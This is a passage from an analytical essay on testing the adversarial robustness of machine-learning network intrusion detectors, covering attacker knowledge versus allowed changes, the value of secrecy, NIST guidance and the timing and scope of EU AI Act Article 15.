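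Both sides can overlook the difference between what attackers know and what they can change. Take the two-feature detector from the first section, which flags any flow with a score above 0 and gives one malicious flow a score of 0.70. An attacker who knows the model completely but can change each feature by only 0.05 lowers the score to 0.35, and the detector still flags the flow. An attacker who knows nothing about the model can halve the packet rate, from 600 to 300 packets per second, which lowers the score to −0.50 and gets the flow through. A test that gives the attacker full knowledge but allows only small changes is therefore not a worst case, and it can miss the low-effort attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues consider most likely.

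Secrecy also helps some defences more than others. MELON, one of the language-model defences, relies partly on a hidden prompt. The search by Nasr and colleagues beat it 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so secrecy gave little protection. For Kitsune and port scans, it mattered much more whether the attacker knew the features. A developer who wants credit for secrecy can report results for both an informed and an uninformed attacker under the same realistic limits. The result for the informed attacker also shows how much protection would remain if the details leaked.

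### What official texts ask for

NIST's voluntary guidance, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which the table above also lists. According to the OECD's summary, it pairs each category of attack with mitigations and assesses their limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that the agency called on researchers to develop better mitigations. The guidance gives developers common terms for stating a robustness claim, but it doesn't certify detectors.

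The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires systems it classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15, which sets this requirement, lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate, but it sets no perturbation budget or minimum score. Technical standards are supposed to supply such detail, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, cites that delay as one reason for changing the timetable.

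The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including some used in critical infrastructure, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

Most network intrusion detectors probably fall outside Article 15 even after those dates. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component, for example in running an electricity supply. Recital 55 of the original Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, though recitals only guide how courts read a law and don't create rules. The 2026 amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, and its recitals tie the term to systems whose provider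 intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A detector that only alerts security staff is unlikely to qualify, but one sold to shut down a turbine before an intruder can damage it might. Companies that buy an ordinary detector therefore can't rely on Article 15 for a testable robustness claim and would have to ask for one in the contract.
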